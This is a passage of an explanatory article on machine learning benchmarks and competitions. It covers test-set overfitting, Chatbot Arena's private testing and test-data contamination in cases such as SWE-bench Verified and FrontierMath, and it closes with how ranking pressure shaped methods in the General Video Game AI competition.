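- The models may have adapted to the old images, which Recht and colleagues call the adaptivity gap.
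- The new images may differ systematically from the old ones in spite of all the care taken, which they call the distribution gap.

Chance could explain only about one point on a test of this size. To separate the other two causes, Recht and colleagues compared older models with newer ones. The newer models' gains were larger on the new images, whereas they should have shrunk or disappeared if researchers had been fitting the old test set more and more closely. Each point gained on the old ImageNet test corresponded to about 1.1 points on the new one, and each point on CIFAR-10 to about 1.7. The order of the models hardly changed. AlexNet, which set off the deep learning boom in 2012, was 64th on both ImageNet tests, and the model in first place fell only to third.

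Recht and colleagues concluded that the new images were slightly harder. When they used only the easiest images they had collected, accuracies almost exactly matched the original ones. The comparison is good evidence that overfitting did not increase over time. It is weaker evidence against a fixed amount of overfitting shared by all the models, since that would lower every score on the new images without changing the models' ranking or the rate of progress.

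Salaudeen and Hardt (2024) made *ImageNot* as different from ImageNet as they could while keeping the same size, with 1,000 categories of 1,000 images each. None of the categories appears in ImageNet. Software chose the images from a huge web collection by comparing their captions with each category's definition. Nobody checked the labels, so many are wrong.

They then took nine well-known model designs, from AlexNet to designs of the early 2020s, and trained each from scratch on the new images. Each design had the same limited budget for tuning, so the experimenters could not keep adjusting one until it ranked where they expected. The best reached about 60 percent, compared with 85 on ImageNet, but the nine designs finished in the same order on both datasets. Their improvements over AlexNet were also nearly proportional on the two datasets, with a correlation of 0.99.

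This tested whether the designs were better in general, and for these nine the answer seems to be yes. But Salaudeen and Hardt chose designs that had each marked a notable advance, and such designs are the most likely to do well elsewhere. The result gives little evidence about two neighbours on a leaderboard that differ by half a point. Salaudeen and Hardt also cite earlier work by Kornblith and colleagues, where rankings did not carry over cleanly to some smaller and older datasets.

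### Why rankings survived when scores did not

Researchers have proposed several reasons why reusing test data did so little damage. Blum and Hardt suggested that people who use a test set only to check whether a new model clearly beats the old best are in effect following the Ladder, even if no software enforces it. Mania and colleagues pointed to the similarity between models, which makes their scores less likely to differ by chance.

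Moritz Hardt, who worked on both the Ladder and ImageNot, gave a broader account in *the emerging science of machine learning benchmarks* (2025), an article for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems. According to statistical theory, test data should be locked away, but researchers put it on the internet for everyone to use. Hardt calls benchmarks "the mistake that made machine learning" because, by that theory, they should have failed. Hardt thinks they succeeded because a benchmark's useful product is its ranking, and rankings carry over to new data much better than scores do.

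A new test with blurrier photographs or more wrong labels lowers every model's accuracy but can leave their ranking unchanged. Suppose that a tenth of the labels are wrong and no model's answer ever matches a wrong label. A model with a true accuracy of 90 percent will then score 81, and one with 80 percent will score 72. Both scores are too low, but the models are still in the right order. A change in the data alters the ranking only if it affects some models much more than others.

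These studies looked at older models, for which that condition was easier to meet. Most performed one task, and in contests like ImageNet's they learned from training data that the organisers supplied. Large language models learn from vast collections of web text that differ from company to company, and evaluators usually don't know what is in them. Hardt argues that this threatens the rankings themselves, because a model that has seen a lot of material resembling the test task may beat a better model that has seen little.

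Hardt's group calls this training on the test task. It differs from contamination because the training data need not contain any actual test questions. For example, a company might include thousands of multiple-choice questions because popular benchmarks use that format. The remedy Hardt describes is to fine-tune every model on the same examples of the task before testing it. If model A leads model B by 70 to 65 percent, but B leads by 75 to 72 after this fine-tuning, A's original lead came from its earlier training on the task.

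A researcher who wants to know which model is the better starting point should use the ranking after fine-tuning. A customer who plans to use a model as it comes may care more about the original scores, if the test resembles the customer's own work. The extra training requires access to the model's weights or a fine-tuning service, which outsiders don't always have.

Hardt adds that language model benchmarks usually combine many tasks, so they also have the instability that Zhang and Hardt measured. ImageNet's good record is therefore not a reason to trust a modern leaderboard.

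### Private testing in Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena, a website that opened in 2023, seemed to have solved the problem of reused tests because its questions come from visitors. A visitor types a request, sees answers from two anonymous models and votes for the better one. The site converts the votes into ratings with the Bradley-Terry model, which gives each language model i a strength πᵢ and assumes that i beats j with probability πᵢ/(πᵢ + πⱼ). On the site's scale, a 100-point lead corresponds to winning about 64 percent of votes. The leaderboard has no deadline and never declares a final winner, so it isn't a competition in the sense used here, but companies compete hard for first place.

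*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined records of two million of these contests between models, covering 243 models from 42 providers. It found that some companies tested many unreleased versions under anonymous names and published only the result they preferred. Meta had 27 such versions on the main leaderboard in the run-up to the release of Llama 4, and Google had ten between January and March 2025. The paper identified another 16 from Meta on the leaderboard for models that work with images.

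When a company publishes the best of many results, it creates a winner's curse that readers can't correct for unless they know how many versions the company tested. Singh and colleagues simulated the size of the effect, but their two figures are hard to reconcile. They give a gain of about 100 points from testing ten versions in one passage and about 50 points from testing 20 in another.

The researchers also tested repeated submissions on the real site. Most of them worked at Cohere, a company with its own models on the leaderboard. They entered two identical copies of one of these models, which received ratings of 1,069 and 1,052, with four other models ranked between them. The researchers then entered two different versions of a larger model, which received 1,097 and 1,059, with nine models ranked between them.

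LMArena disputed much of this in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*. It said the simulated gain depended on an arbitrary assumption about how much the versions varied. It estimated a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, which would shrink towards zero as new votes came in. It also pointed out that the ratings of the identical copies were within each other's margins of error, and argued that private testing is good if it helps a company find its best model.

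The reply is right about the identical copies, but a company that publishes the higher of two ratings is still exploiting random differences. The argument about new votes is stronger. If a company picks one version out of 27 and the site then rates it only on votes cast after the choice, the luck disappears and any real superiority remains. Kaggle's private leaderboard is based on the same reasoning. This works only if enough new votes arrive before people act on the published rating.

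Private testing also gives companies data. Google and OpenAI had received an estimated 19.2 and 20.4 percent of all the data from the site, while 83 models with downloadable weights had together received 29.7 percent. To test how much the data helped, Singh and colleagues fine-tuned three copies of a small model, with 0, 30 and 70 percent of the training examples coming from the Arena. They tested the copies on ArenaHard, a fixed set of 500 requests collected from Arena users, with another language model as the judge. The copies' win rates against Llama 3.1 8B were 23.5, 42.7 and 49.9 percent. Their scores on the general knowledge exam MMLU were 66.5, 64.4 and 65.9 percent, so the Arena data did not help there.

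LMArena replied that a fixed test with an automatic judge is not the same as the Arena, although Singh and colleagues cite a 98.6 percent correlation between the two. Their description of the result as overfitting is also questionable, because the extra training improved performance on other requests of the same kind, as successful learning does. The model became better suited to Arena users but no better at school subjects. Whether that is a fault depends on how well Arena users represent other users. Part of the gain may come from repeated requests, since 7.3 percent of those Cohere received through the site in December 2024 appeared again word for word in January.

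The Llama 4 release showed how a rating can mislead even if it is statistically sound. In April 2025, Meta publicised the LMArena rating of an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick, which was a different model from the one it released for download. The rating came from real visitors' votes on the experimental model. In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), LMArena wrote that Meta should have made it clearer that this was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". LMArena also added the downloadable version to its ranking, released more than 2,000 of the experimental model's contests for inspection and promised to tighten its rules.

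LMArena and Singh and colleagues also disagree about whether the private tests were secret. In March 2024, LMSYS (2024), the group then running the site, published a policy stating that companies could test unreleased models anonymously and withdraw them. LMArena cites this as proof that there was no hidden policy. Singh and colleagues found no private models from university laboratories, and they maintain that only some companies knew they could test many versions at once. LMArena's *Chatbot Arena Policy*, a later version of the rules, explicitly gave all providers this right. It also introduced a public list of retired models from June 2025, after Singh and colleagues found that 205 models had almost stopped appearing although the site listed only 47 as retired.

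Singh and colleagues had asked for more, including a limit of perhaps three private versions at a time and permanent publication of every score, but the operators adopted neither. The rules of April 30, 2026, in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* still allow companies to test several versions and receive the results privately, but a company can no longer stop the test of a public model once it has begun. If a model went through anonymous testing before its release, the site marks its rating as preliminary until enough new votes arrive. In 2025 the operators had planned this label only for cases with more than ten versions in parallel. The new rule removes much of the luck from the rating if the later votes outweigh the earlier ones, but readers still don't learn how many versions a company tried.

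### Which features create the risk

The majority-vote attack does more damage when the number of submissions is large relative to the number of test cases. Submitting a thousand random files gains 11 points on a test of 4,000 questions, but only about 2 points on a test of 100,000. Organisers can therefore compensate for a small test by allowing fewer submissions. The Kaggle contests with large gaps suggest that organisers should worry most when the test has only a few hundred cases. These cases must be independent to count towards the size of the test, as the contest with recordings from seven people showed.

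The detail of the feedback can matter even more. If a leaderboard reported which yes-or-no questions each file got right, a single submission would reveal every answer. This is a problem for benchmarks in the strict sense, because the detailed results that make them useful to readers also make their test cases easier to fit. A competition that shows one rounded score reveals much less. Benchmark makers can reduce the problem by publishing the full score matrix only after testing ends, or by using new test cases in the next round.

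When developers are free to withhold results, others can't tell how many attempts they made. Developers can do this on Chatbot Arena and on any public benchmark they can run on their own computers, where they can publish the best of many runs. Competitions usually restrict this freedom by scoring the final entries on data that nobody has used before.

All these features can occur in either format, and none requires a declared winner. Volz and Naujoks's second proposition, that ranking invites overfitting, is plausible as a claim about motives, since first place gives people a reason to exploit whatever access they have to the test. But none of these studies compares ranked teams with unranked ones that had the same access, so the effect of ranking itself remains unmeasured. On Kaggle, the final ranking even gave teams a reason to avoid overfitting, because a team that fitted the public questions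 too closely lost places at the end, as Motl's team did.

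## Leaked test data and the case for competitions

The strongest case for competitions starts from the finding that Kaggle teams seldom overfit badly. This surprised Sculley and colleagues, who now consider leakage the greater danger, at least for generative AI (systems such as language models that produce text, code or images). A company that trains a model on much of the internet can easily include a published test and its answers, and outsiders usually can't tell whether it did.

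### Similar data and novel tasks

Sculley and colleagues distinguish two meanings of "generalisation". In traditional machine learning, a model generalises if it does well on new examples from the same source as its training data, which is what a holdout set tests. New photographs of cats and dogs, for instance, may closely resemble the ones the model learned from.

Sculley and colleagues argue that people expect more of a language model and want it to handle problems unlike any it has met. A test of this ability must therefore leave out every question that is too close to something in the training data. They picture a small ring around each training example, with all the test questions outside the rings. Good reasoning problems tend to be hard to solve but easy to check. If a model already has the answer, it can recall it, and the problem does not test its reasoning.

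The weak point is deciding how similar a test question can be to the training data. Sculley and colleagues leave open how to measure similarity and how much is too much, and nobody outside a company can compare a question with training data that the company keeps secret. Choosing novel tasks also creates a statistical problem. Ordinary test data are a sample of the cases to come, but if organisers choose tasks for being unlike anything before them, it is less clear what the tasks are a sample of. Some users also don't need novel tasks. For example, a firm that wants a model to read ordinary invoices should test it on those.

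The distinction does identify a problem that hiding the test data can't solve. ARC Prize keeps the official test puzzles for ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2 private, but they resemble the public ones. When it tested Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, the model correctly matched numbers to ARC's colours in its reasoning, although the instructions mentioned neither ARC nor its colours. ARC Prize took this as a strong sign that the model had learned from a lot of ARC material. It believes this helps models solve the private puzzles too, but doesn't know how much.

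### Why a published test counts as leaked

There is plenty of evidence that test questions end up in training data. *Infini-gram mini* (2025) searched a large public collection of web text and counted 27.7 percent of the questions in MMLU as contaminated, along with 32.6 percent of those in ARC-Challenge, a school science test unrelated to ARC-AGI. This doesn't prove that any particular model learned the answers. For a more direct check, researchers in 2024 wrote GSM1k, a new test that matches the school mathematics test GSM8K in style and difficulty. Accuracy was up to 13 percent lower on the new test for some families of models, according to *Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models* (2026).

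*Measuring what Matters* (2025) points out that contamination is likely even when developers act in good faith. Sculley and colleagues report that every major language model they tried contained detailed information about the contents of Kaggle's standard test datasets. As a rule of thumb, they propose treating a test as leaked once anyone shares it online or sends it over the internet to a model. The second condition matters because most leading commercial models run on their providers' computers, so an evaluator has to send the provider the questions. Many providers let customers forbid the storage of their questions, but the evaluator still has to trust the provider to keep that policy and follow it without error.

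The rule is strict and would exclude some tests that are still sound. A published question may never reach a training set, and a model may not remember a question that did. But evaluators can seldom find out, so Sculley and colleagues prefer to assume that the model has seen and remembered any published question.

### What contests offer instead

In ordinary research, one team publishes a result and another tries to beat it months later, when the test may already be in the training data. In a contest, hundreds or thousands of teams attempt the task at once, while it is new to all of them. Organisers can also run the entries on isolated computers, so the entrants never see the test questions.

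Contests are safest from leaks when the answers don't exist until the entries are in. In CAFA 5, a contest on predicting what proteins do, 1,625 teams worked on proteins whose functions no laboratory had yet determined. The organisers scored the predictions months later, using newly published findings. The Konwinski Prize, also called the K Prize, goes further by collecting new test cases after the deadline. Organisers can also commission new questions, as the AI Mathematical Olympiad did from an international team of mathematicians.

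Sculley and colleagues did this work at Kaggle, and their evidence comes mostly from the company's own contests. They don't compare how often contests and benchmarks leak test data.

### How Kaggle contests leaked

In the SETI Breakthrough Listen contest, teams had to find simulated alien signals that the organisers had added to real radio telescope data. The organisers had processed the files in order of their labels and had not reset the timestamps. A team could therefore separate files with a signal from files without one by when each file was saved, without examining any radio data.

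The same contest had a second, subtler leak. The organisers' software calculated the artificial signals with 16-bit numbers, while the background recordings used 32-bit numbers, which are more precise. The organisers had matched the averages and standard deviations of the signals to those of the background, but the coarser rounding left a tiny difference that was enough to identify the files with an added signal.

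In the TalkingData contest on fraud in online advertising, the order of the rows leaked information about the labels. When several events had the same timestamp, the data listed positive cases after negative ones. A program could exploit this pattern without using any evidence of fraud, but it would be useless on a live stream of events, which aren't sorted by label.

The leak in the LANL earthquake contest came from a research paper that described the test dataset, with some summary statistics and a graph. A few teams found the paper and used it. A team that knows the average of the hidden answers can, for example, shift all its predictions towards that average.

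Deadlines and hidden answers didn't prevent these leaks, because the organisers had given away the information themselves. Benchmark makers can make the same mistakes. Sculley and colleagues think the risk is greater in open contests, where teams will exploit anything that raises their score, sometimes without realising it. But they argue that a large crowd finds leaks quickly, and organisers can then correct them for everyone. Contestants do discuss the contests a lot, and the median featured contest on Kaggle drew 1,400 forum messages in a year. However, a team that finds a leak has a reason to keep quiet until the deadline, and the known cases are only those that somebody reported.

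### The decline of SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench Verified is the clearest recent case of a published benchmark that stopped being useful. Each of its 500 tasks comes from a bug that programmers reported and fixed in open-source software. A model receives the report and the old code and must write a fix, which passes if it satisfies automated tests that the model can't see. OpenAI released the benchmark in August 2024, after experts reviewed 1,699 tasks and removed the poor ones. It announced in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) that it had stopped reporting scores.

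One reason was the quality of the tasks. OpenAI audited 138 tasks that its older model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 runs, with at least six engineers reviewing each. The engineers found serious flaws in 82 of them (59.4 percent). In 49 of these, the checks rejected correct repairs over details that the task didn't require. One task's checks required a function called "get_annotation", which the instructions didn't mention. In another 26, the checks covered features that the instructions left out.

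The other reason was contamination. OpenAI had GPT-5 question three models from different companies about each task, for up to 15 turns, to see what they had memorized. All three reproduced the original repairs or exact details of the instructions for some tasks. Gemini 3 Flash reproduced both for one task when given only the task's identification number. GPT-5.2 had also solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one of them, the checks required a setting that the instructions didn't clearly specify, and the model recalled in its reasoning that a later version of the software had added it.

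These two faults make each other worse. If the checks require an unstated detail, a good programmer will probably fail, while a model that remembers the original repair will pass. A model that failed all 82 flawed tasks could score at most 83.6 percent. The record was already 80.9 percent, which left little room for improvement without memory or luck. But OpenAI didn't estimate how many points contamination had added to any score, and evidence that a model remembered some tasks doesn't show how it solved the rest.

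Information can also leak during a test. Epoch AI, a research organisation, runs the SWE-bench Verified benchmark independently and now labels it "Flawed". Its page *SWE-bench Verified* describes two precautions. Epoch AI blocks internet access, and it deletes the part of each project's history that came after the fault report, because a model could find the human repair there. Without these precautions, even a new model whose training data contained no test material could cheat.

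### Benchmarks with hidden questions

Benchmark makers can hide or renew their questions without holding a contest, and many now do. *M-GATE* (2026), a test of grammar and translation, uses private questions and a public leaderboard. *LiveClin* (2026), a medical test, is designed to be updated continuously. Results so far suggest that both methods reduce leakage but that neither guarantees a good test.

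OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement for SWE-bench Verified. Deng, Da and colleagues (2025), in *SWE-Bench Pro*, divided its 1,865 tasks into three sets to guard against contamination and overfitting. They published 731 tasks from projects whose licences discourage companies from training on the code. They held back 858 similar tasks to check for overfitting later, and bought or otherwise obtained private company code for the other 276. At launch, the best scores were 23.3 percent on the public tasks and 17.8 percent on the company ones. Deng and colleagues attribute the gap to the greater complexity of company code, so it doesn't cleanly measure contamination. The held-back tasks are better for that because they resemble the public ones.

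OpenAI found less contamination in SWE-Bench Pro, and no model could reproduce a complete repair from memory. But the day after OpenAI recommended the benchmark, the post *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* reported an audit of 100 tasks. In many of them, the checks barely tested the requested feature, and in one they accepted only a wrong answer. OpenAI withdrew its recommendation in July 2026. Its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30 percent of the tasks are broken, and notes that the best score on the public set had risen from 23.3 to 80.3 percent in eight months. Running the same models on the held-back tasks would show how much of that gain carries over.

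A company can have access to most of the questions and answers in a hidden test on which its own models compete. OpenAI paid for FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems, and Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* explains that OpenAI owns 300 of the questions and has access to all but 50 of them, including the solutions.

Epoch AI later compared an OpenAI model's results on problems with and without this access. According to Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*, GPT-5.4 Pro solved 52 percent of the main problems whose solutions OpenAI had and 42 percent of those whose solutions it lacked. On the hardest tier, it solved 25 percent of the problems with accessible solutions and 55 percent of those with hidden solutions. Neither difference was statistically significant, which is mildly reassuring, but the samples were too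 small to settle the matter. Only 53 of the main problems had hidden solutions, so the result for the main problems is compatible with anything from a 5-point disadvantage to a 25-point advantage from access. OpenAI also had the wording of those 53 problems.

The model solved one of the hardest problems, apparently with the help of a 2011 preprint that let it skip much of the intended work. The problem's author hadn't known about the preprint, which shows that a question can be kept secret even though most of its answer has already been published.

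### Benchmarks with new questions

Competitions for people regularly produce new questions. In *MathArena*, Balunovic, Dekoninck and colleagues (2025) tested language models on human mathematics contests within a few days of each event, before companies were likely to have trained on the problems. They published the questions and the models' answers so others could check the results. The leaderboard included a warning for any model released after the contest.

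They also used the human results to measure contamination. A model of constant ability should rank about equally high among the human entrants to AIME, a well-known American school contest, in 2024 and 2025, even if the 2024 problems were easier. Many models scored 10 to 20 percentage points higher on the 2024 problems than this comparison predicted. The gap was much smaller for HMMT, a less prominent contest. This is some of the best evidence that exposure inflates scores, because the comparison with human entrants accounts for differences in difficulty.

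Even in a new contest, AIME 2025, Balunovic and colleagues found that eight of the 30 problems had similar versions already online, though most of these were easy and didn't affect the overall results. *CoArena* (2026) describes a site where users write new tasks for AI agents. It counts a comparison between two agents as clean only if the task is newer than both agents' training data, but notes that a user could still submit a near copy of an older public task.

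The first K Prize, a programming competition, closed to entries in March 2025 with 616 teams, according to Konwinski's *K Prize round one closed; what's next* (2025). Digital Watch's *New benchmark exposes limits of current AI tools* reports that the winner solved 7.5 percent of the tasks, when the best score on SWE-bench Verified was about 75 percent. The gap seems to point to extensive contamination of SWE-bench, but the contest also ran offline with limited computing power, which favoured small models. All Global News' *AI Coding Challenge Results* reports that Konwinski wasn't sure whether the gap came from contamination or from the difficulty of finding new software faults to use.

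It is fairer to test the same models on old and new tasks. *SWE-rebench* (Badertdinov, Golubev and colleagues, 2025) describes an automatic system that turns recent software faults into tasks. Four of the models it compares came out before any of the new tasks existed, and the table gives the percentage of tasks each one solved.

| Model | SWE-bench Verified | New tasks, March–April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
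| DeepSeek-V3 (December 2024) | 35.2 | 21.9 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 18.1 | 11.2 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 11.3 | 9.3 |
| Qwen2.5 Coder 32B | 4.9 | 3.2 |

All four did worse on the new tasks, but their order stayed the same, as it did for the older image models on new photographs. Here too, the fall reflects more than contamination. Badertdinov and colleagues acknowledge that automatic collection lets through some badly described or unsolvable tasks, which lower every model's score. The program they used to judge whether a task's checks were fair agreed with human reviewers only 67 percent of the time.

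A public, fixed benchmark has no answers to leak if its problems are unsolved. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) contains 68 mathematical problems that nobody had solved by August 2026. A model has to prove or disprove each one in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. GPT-6 Astra, one of five models tested with a budget of $300 per problem, solved 3 percent. Epoch AI (2026) reports that 17 of the problems now have solutions. At the end of October, the training data of every model Epoch AI had tested still predated all of these solutions. Future models may learn them in training, so a problem is protected from leakage only while it remains open. For its open problems, the benchmark is an exception to the claim by Sculley and colleagues that no published, fixed benchmark can resist leakage.

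### The price of secrecy and novelty

If outsiders can't see a benchmark's questions, they can't reproduce its results or correct the questions. In June 2026, Epoch AI corrected 135 FrontierMath problems and removed 12 more, in total 42 percent of the set, according to its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*. Digital Applied's *FrontierMath v2* (2026) reports that the corrections raised scores but left the rankings largely unchanged. Publishing the questions might have exposed the errors sooner, though SWE-bench Verified was public and its errors remained for a year and a half.

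If they must choose, Sculley and colleagues prefer a result that leakage hasn't distorted to one that others can reproduce. They suggest that researchers repeat the procedure with new tasks instead of rerunning the same test. One compromise is to publish half the questions, as the FACTS Grounding benchmark does. Outsiders can then check part of the result, and a model that does much better on the public half may have trained on it.

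New questions also make it hard to compare scores across years. If the winning score rises from 40 to 50 percent, the entrants may have improved or the questions may have become easier. Balunovic and colleagues could use human scores to tell which had happened, but most AI contests have no human entrants. Organisers can instead run a past winner on the new test if they have kept a working copy.

Competition deadlines shut out good ideas that arrive late. Sculley and colleagues reply that combining the entries to a finished contest gives a result hardly better than the top entries. They infer that the teams extracted nearly all the useful information in the data. But this is evidence only about the methods people tried, not about methods yet to be invented. For example, no combination of the 2025 entries to the ARC-AGI-2 contest would have predicted the rise in the winning score from 24 percent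 that year to 91 percent in 2026.

Isolating a contest's questions protects them but also excludes most leading commercial models, as in the ARC Prize contest. If evaluators do test those models, the rule that Sculley and colleagues propose would let them use each set of questions for only one round, whether they call the event a benchmark or a competition.

### What the competition format adds

Most of the protection that Sculley and colleagues credit to competitions comes from keeping test data secret and new. The K Prize, a competition, and SWE-rebench, a benchmark, both use recent software faults. Sculley and colleagues' argument is therefore strong against old, published tests but much weaker against benchmarks in general.

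One advantage of competitions is that entrants hand over a finished system before the final test, so they can't adjust it after seeing the questions. A benchmark has similar protection when it tests a downloadable model that is older than the questions, but the owner of a commercial model could update it without telling anyone. Balunovic and colleagues consider such an update unlikely within the few days between a contest and their tests.

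A contest can also attract far more people than a benchmark's makers could hire. In four weeks, teams in the OpenVaccine contest achieved a 25 percent improvement in predicting how quickly mRNA vaccines degrade. The organisers then confirmed that the solutions worked on much longer RNA molecules than the contest had used. Benchmark makers usually test existing systems, whereas a prize can persuade thousands of people to build new ones and examine the data closely. That scrutiny is a benefit of ranking pressure, but the pressure also gives teams a reason to exploit any leak they find.

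## How ranking changes the methods that get built

Over some years, ranking pressure can also influence which methods a field has to choose from, because researchers tend to drop methods that score badly on the accepted test and keep working on those that score well. This can happen even if every score is accurate and nobody exploits a leak.

### How problems and methods select each other

*Testing Heuristics* (Hooker, 1995) described how ranking shaped research on search algorithms. A researcher with a new idea usually tested it against known algorithms on a standard set of problems. The researcher submitted a paper if the new algorithm won, and the idea counted as a failure if it lost.

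The standard problems had come from earlier papers of the same kind. Researchers seldom published a paper unless their algorithm did well on most of the problems in it, so problems that existing algorithms could solve were more likely to become standard. In Hooker's words, "problems begin to design algorithms": an algorithm with different strengths was tested on few of the problems it was good at, so its own author was likely to give it up.

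An invented example shows how strong the effect can be. Suppose there are 100 scheduling problems and 100 routing problems. An old method solves 90 of the scheduling problems and 30 of the routing problems, while a new method solves 30 of the scheduling problems and 90 of the routing problems. The benchmark consists of the 120 problems that the old method solves, because researchers have published only those. The table gives the number of problems solved, assuming that the two methods succeed independently within each type of problem.

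| | Scheduling (100) | Routing (100) | All problems (200) | Benchmark (120) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old method | 90 | 30 | 120 | 120 |
| New method | 30 | 90 | 120 | 54 |
| Both together | 93 | 93 | 186 | 120 |

The two methods are equally good on the whole collection, but the new one solves less than half of the benchmark. Together they solve 186 of the 200 problems. The benchmark doesn't show this benefit, because the old method already solves every problem in it. Real papers include some failures, so the actual effect will be weaker.

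Hooker also gives a real example from linear programming, the task of finding the best plan under linear constraints. The established simplex method moves along the edges of the set of possible plans, while interior-point methods cut through the middle. Lustig, Marsten and Shanno suggested that if interior-point methods had arrived a couple of years later, after simplex software had greatly improved, researchers might have thought them too unpromising to pursue. Their guess has more to do with the advantage that polished software gives an established method than with the choice of problems.

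Hooker did not count the good methods researchers had abandoned, which would be difficult because researchers rarely publish failures. Most of these races took place in ordinary papers, so the argument doesn't depend on formal contests. Hooker praised the DIMACS challenges, in which participants submitted programs for testing on shared problems, for encouraging more responsible testing. But Hooker objected that competing programs differed in too many ways for anyone to learn why one beat another, and proposed controlled experiments as the remedy.

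### A contest designed against specialisation

Contests on a single game can produce methods that fit only that game. The Simulated Car Racing Competition ran for more than five years, and its entries became faster. But Perez-Liebana and colleagues report that the entries also contained increasing amounts of game-specific engineering, and arguably less general AI. In *The 2014 General Video Game Playing Competition*, Perez, Samothrakis and colleagues write that the winner of one such contest would probably do no better than chance in another.

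The General Video Game AI competition began in 2014 as a response to this problem. Its organisers designed 30 simple arcade games with five levels each. Entrants could study ten of them while building their programs. They could also submit a program to a server and see its score on ten more games, without learning what those games were. The remaining ten decided the ranking, and entrants could not test their programs on them.

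The 2014 ranking covered 14 entries and four sample programs from the organisers. Adrien Couëtoux's program OLETS, which uses the supplied simulator to search possible sequences of actions, came first with 256 wins in 500 plays. The organisers' basic Monte-Carlo tree search program came third with 158 wins, ahead of the versions that entrants had tried to improve.

The points system put specialized programs at a disadvantage. IdealStandard, a program that relied on finding short paths, came first during development on a racing game where OLETS earned no points. In the final it had the fourth-most wins, 134, but finished 13th because it ranked near the top on only one of the ten games.

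OLETS won 80 percent of its plays on the public games and 51 percent on the final ones. The drop probably came from harder final games rather than overfitting, because the sample tree search, which no entrant had tuned to the public games, fell almost as far, from 54 to 32 percent.

By 2018 the competition had held eight rounds for single-player planning programs. YOLOBOT won four of them and Return42 won one. Both are portfolios, programs that contain several algorithms and choose between them for each game. YOLOBOT tries the same action twice in the simulator to see whether the outcome differs. It then plans with best-first search if the game is predictable, or Monte-Carlo tree search if chance is involved. Return42 makes a similar choice with different algorithms.

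These wins show how varied test cases can change the process Hooker described. A method that is good only at predictable games would do badly on its own in this contest, but it is useful to a team that already has a method for the other games, so the ranking rewarded teams for keeping both.

The contest did not produce a program that could play most games well. Perez-Liebana and colleagues report that the best entries rarely won more than about 50 percent of their plays in the contest. Variants of the two most common approaches, tree search and evolutionary search, struggled to exceed 25 percent across all of the more than 100 single-player games. Most proposed improvements helped in only some games. Nelson gave Monte-Carlo tree search up to 30 times as long to decide, and it improved only slightly, so the 40-millisecond limit on each decision was not the main obstacle.

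The organisers had limited influence over what people built. They opened a track for programs that learn without a simulator, but it received only four entries in 2017 and two in 2018, both from the same group. A track for programs that invent game rules received none. Most entrants stayed with single-player planning, the oldest track.

### Which program is best at which game

Researchers have used the contest's programs and games to measure how the programs complement each other. In *Matching Games and Algorithms for General Video Game Playing*, Bontrager, Khalifa and colleagues (2016) had 23 programs play 49 games 25 times each. They sorted the games into four groups twice, once by features such as whether the player can die and once by how well the programs had played them.

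A program called NovTea was best on more games than any other program in three of the four groups based on features and two of the four based on results. Even in the groups it led, it was best on only about a third of the games on average. On four games, no program won a single play.

Bontrager and colleagues used these results to build a simple portfolio. If the player can die and the game has a "use" button, which might fire a weapon, the portfolio runs Couëtoux's program. Otherwise it runs NovTea. It won 695 of 1,225 plays, compared with 637 for NovTea alone and 496 for Couëtoux's program. This comparison probably overstates the portfolio's advantage, because the researchers chose its two programs based on results from the same games.

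With only 25 plays per game, chance also affects which program looks best. If a program wins half its plays, its win rate has a standard error of 10 percentage points, so NovTea may have lost first place on some games through bad luck. *Best Agent Identification for General Game Playing* (Stephenson, Newcombe and colleagues, 2025) used a larger dataset of almost four million plays by 27 programs on 108 games. With about 1,370 plays per program on each game, the standard error falls to roughly 1.4 points.

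Two or more programs tied for the best result on 26 of the 108 games, and each of the other 82 had a single best program. Stephenson and colleagues developed a procedure for identifying a good program for each game, rather than an overall winner, in as few plays as possible. It always runs the program whose next result could most affect the choice. Developers can use the results to train portfolios or to find games that no existing program plays well.

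### What the winners had adapted to

Hiding the games prevents entrants from tailoring a program to any one of them, but they still know what the games have in common. In this competition, for example, the score was usually a good guide to progress. For *Deceptive Games*, Anderson, Stephenson and colleagues (2018) designed games in which the score was a poor guide.

One of these games offers two paths to the exit. One path has a few coins close to the start, while the other has more coins, but too far away for a short-sighted program to detect. A wall closes behind the player after the choice. In another game, the player scores by eating pieces of cheese but dies after eating the tenth. Anderson and colleagues ran 36 programs ten times on each of 11 levels and recorded how often each program found a good strategy.

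The resulting order differed greatly from the official rankings. IceLab came first and MH2015 third, although neither had ever finished above tenth in the competition. MaastCTS2, which had won a round in 2016, came 15th. Anderson and colleagues thought that sophisticated programs might be easier to deceive because they rely on more assumptions about how games work. They also concluded that someone could probably design a set of games to put any chosen program last.

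Part of the reordering came from the ranking rule, which counted the levels on which a program succeeded at least once. If we instead count all successful runs in the published results, IceLab is still first, with 64 out of 110, but MH2015 drops to 19th with 31. The former winners YOLOBOT and YBCriber share second place with 55, and Return42 is next with 51. Anderson and colleagues classify all four leaders as portfolios. Combining methods therefore seems to have been useful beyond the kind of game the teams had built their programs for.

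In *Analyzing the Robustness of General Video Game Playing Agents*, Pérez-Liébana, Samothrakis and colleagues kept the games the same and changed the conditions. They tested four former winners and two sample programs 500 times on each of four games. In some experiments, they replaced a quarter of the chosen actions with random ones. The table shows the percentage of plays each program won, by where the random actions occurred.

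| Program | No random actions | In game and simulator | In game only | In simulator only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLETS | 89 | 50 | 40 | 64 |
| YBCriber | 89 | 49 | 47 | 77 |
| Return42 | 82 | 51 | 34 | 38 |
| YOLOBOT | 73 | 54 | 50 | 64 |
| Sample tree search | 82 | 75 | 69 | 83 |
| Sample genetic algorithm | 78 | 54 | 42 | 57 |

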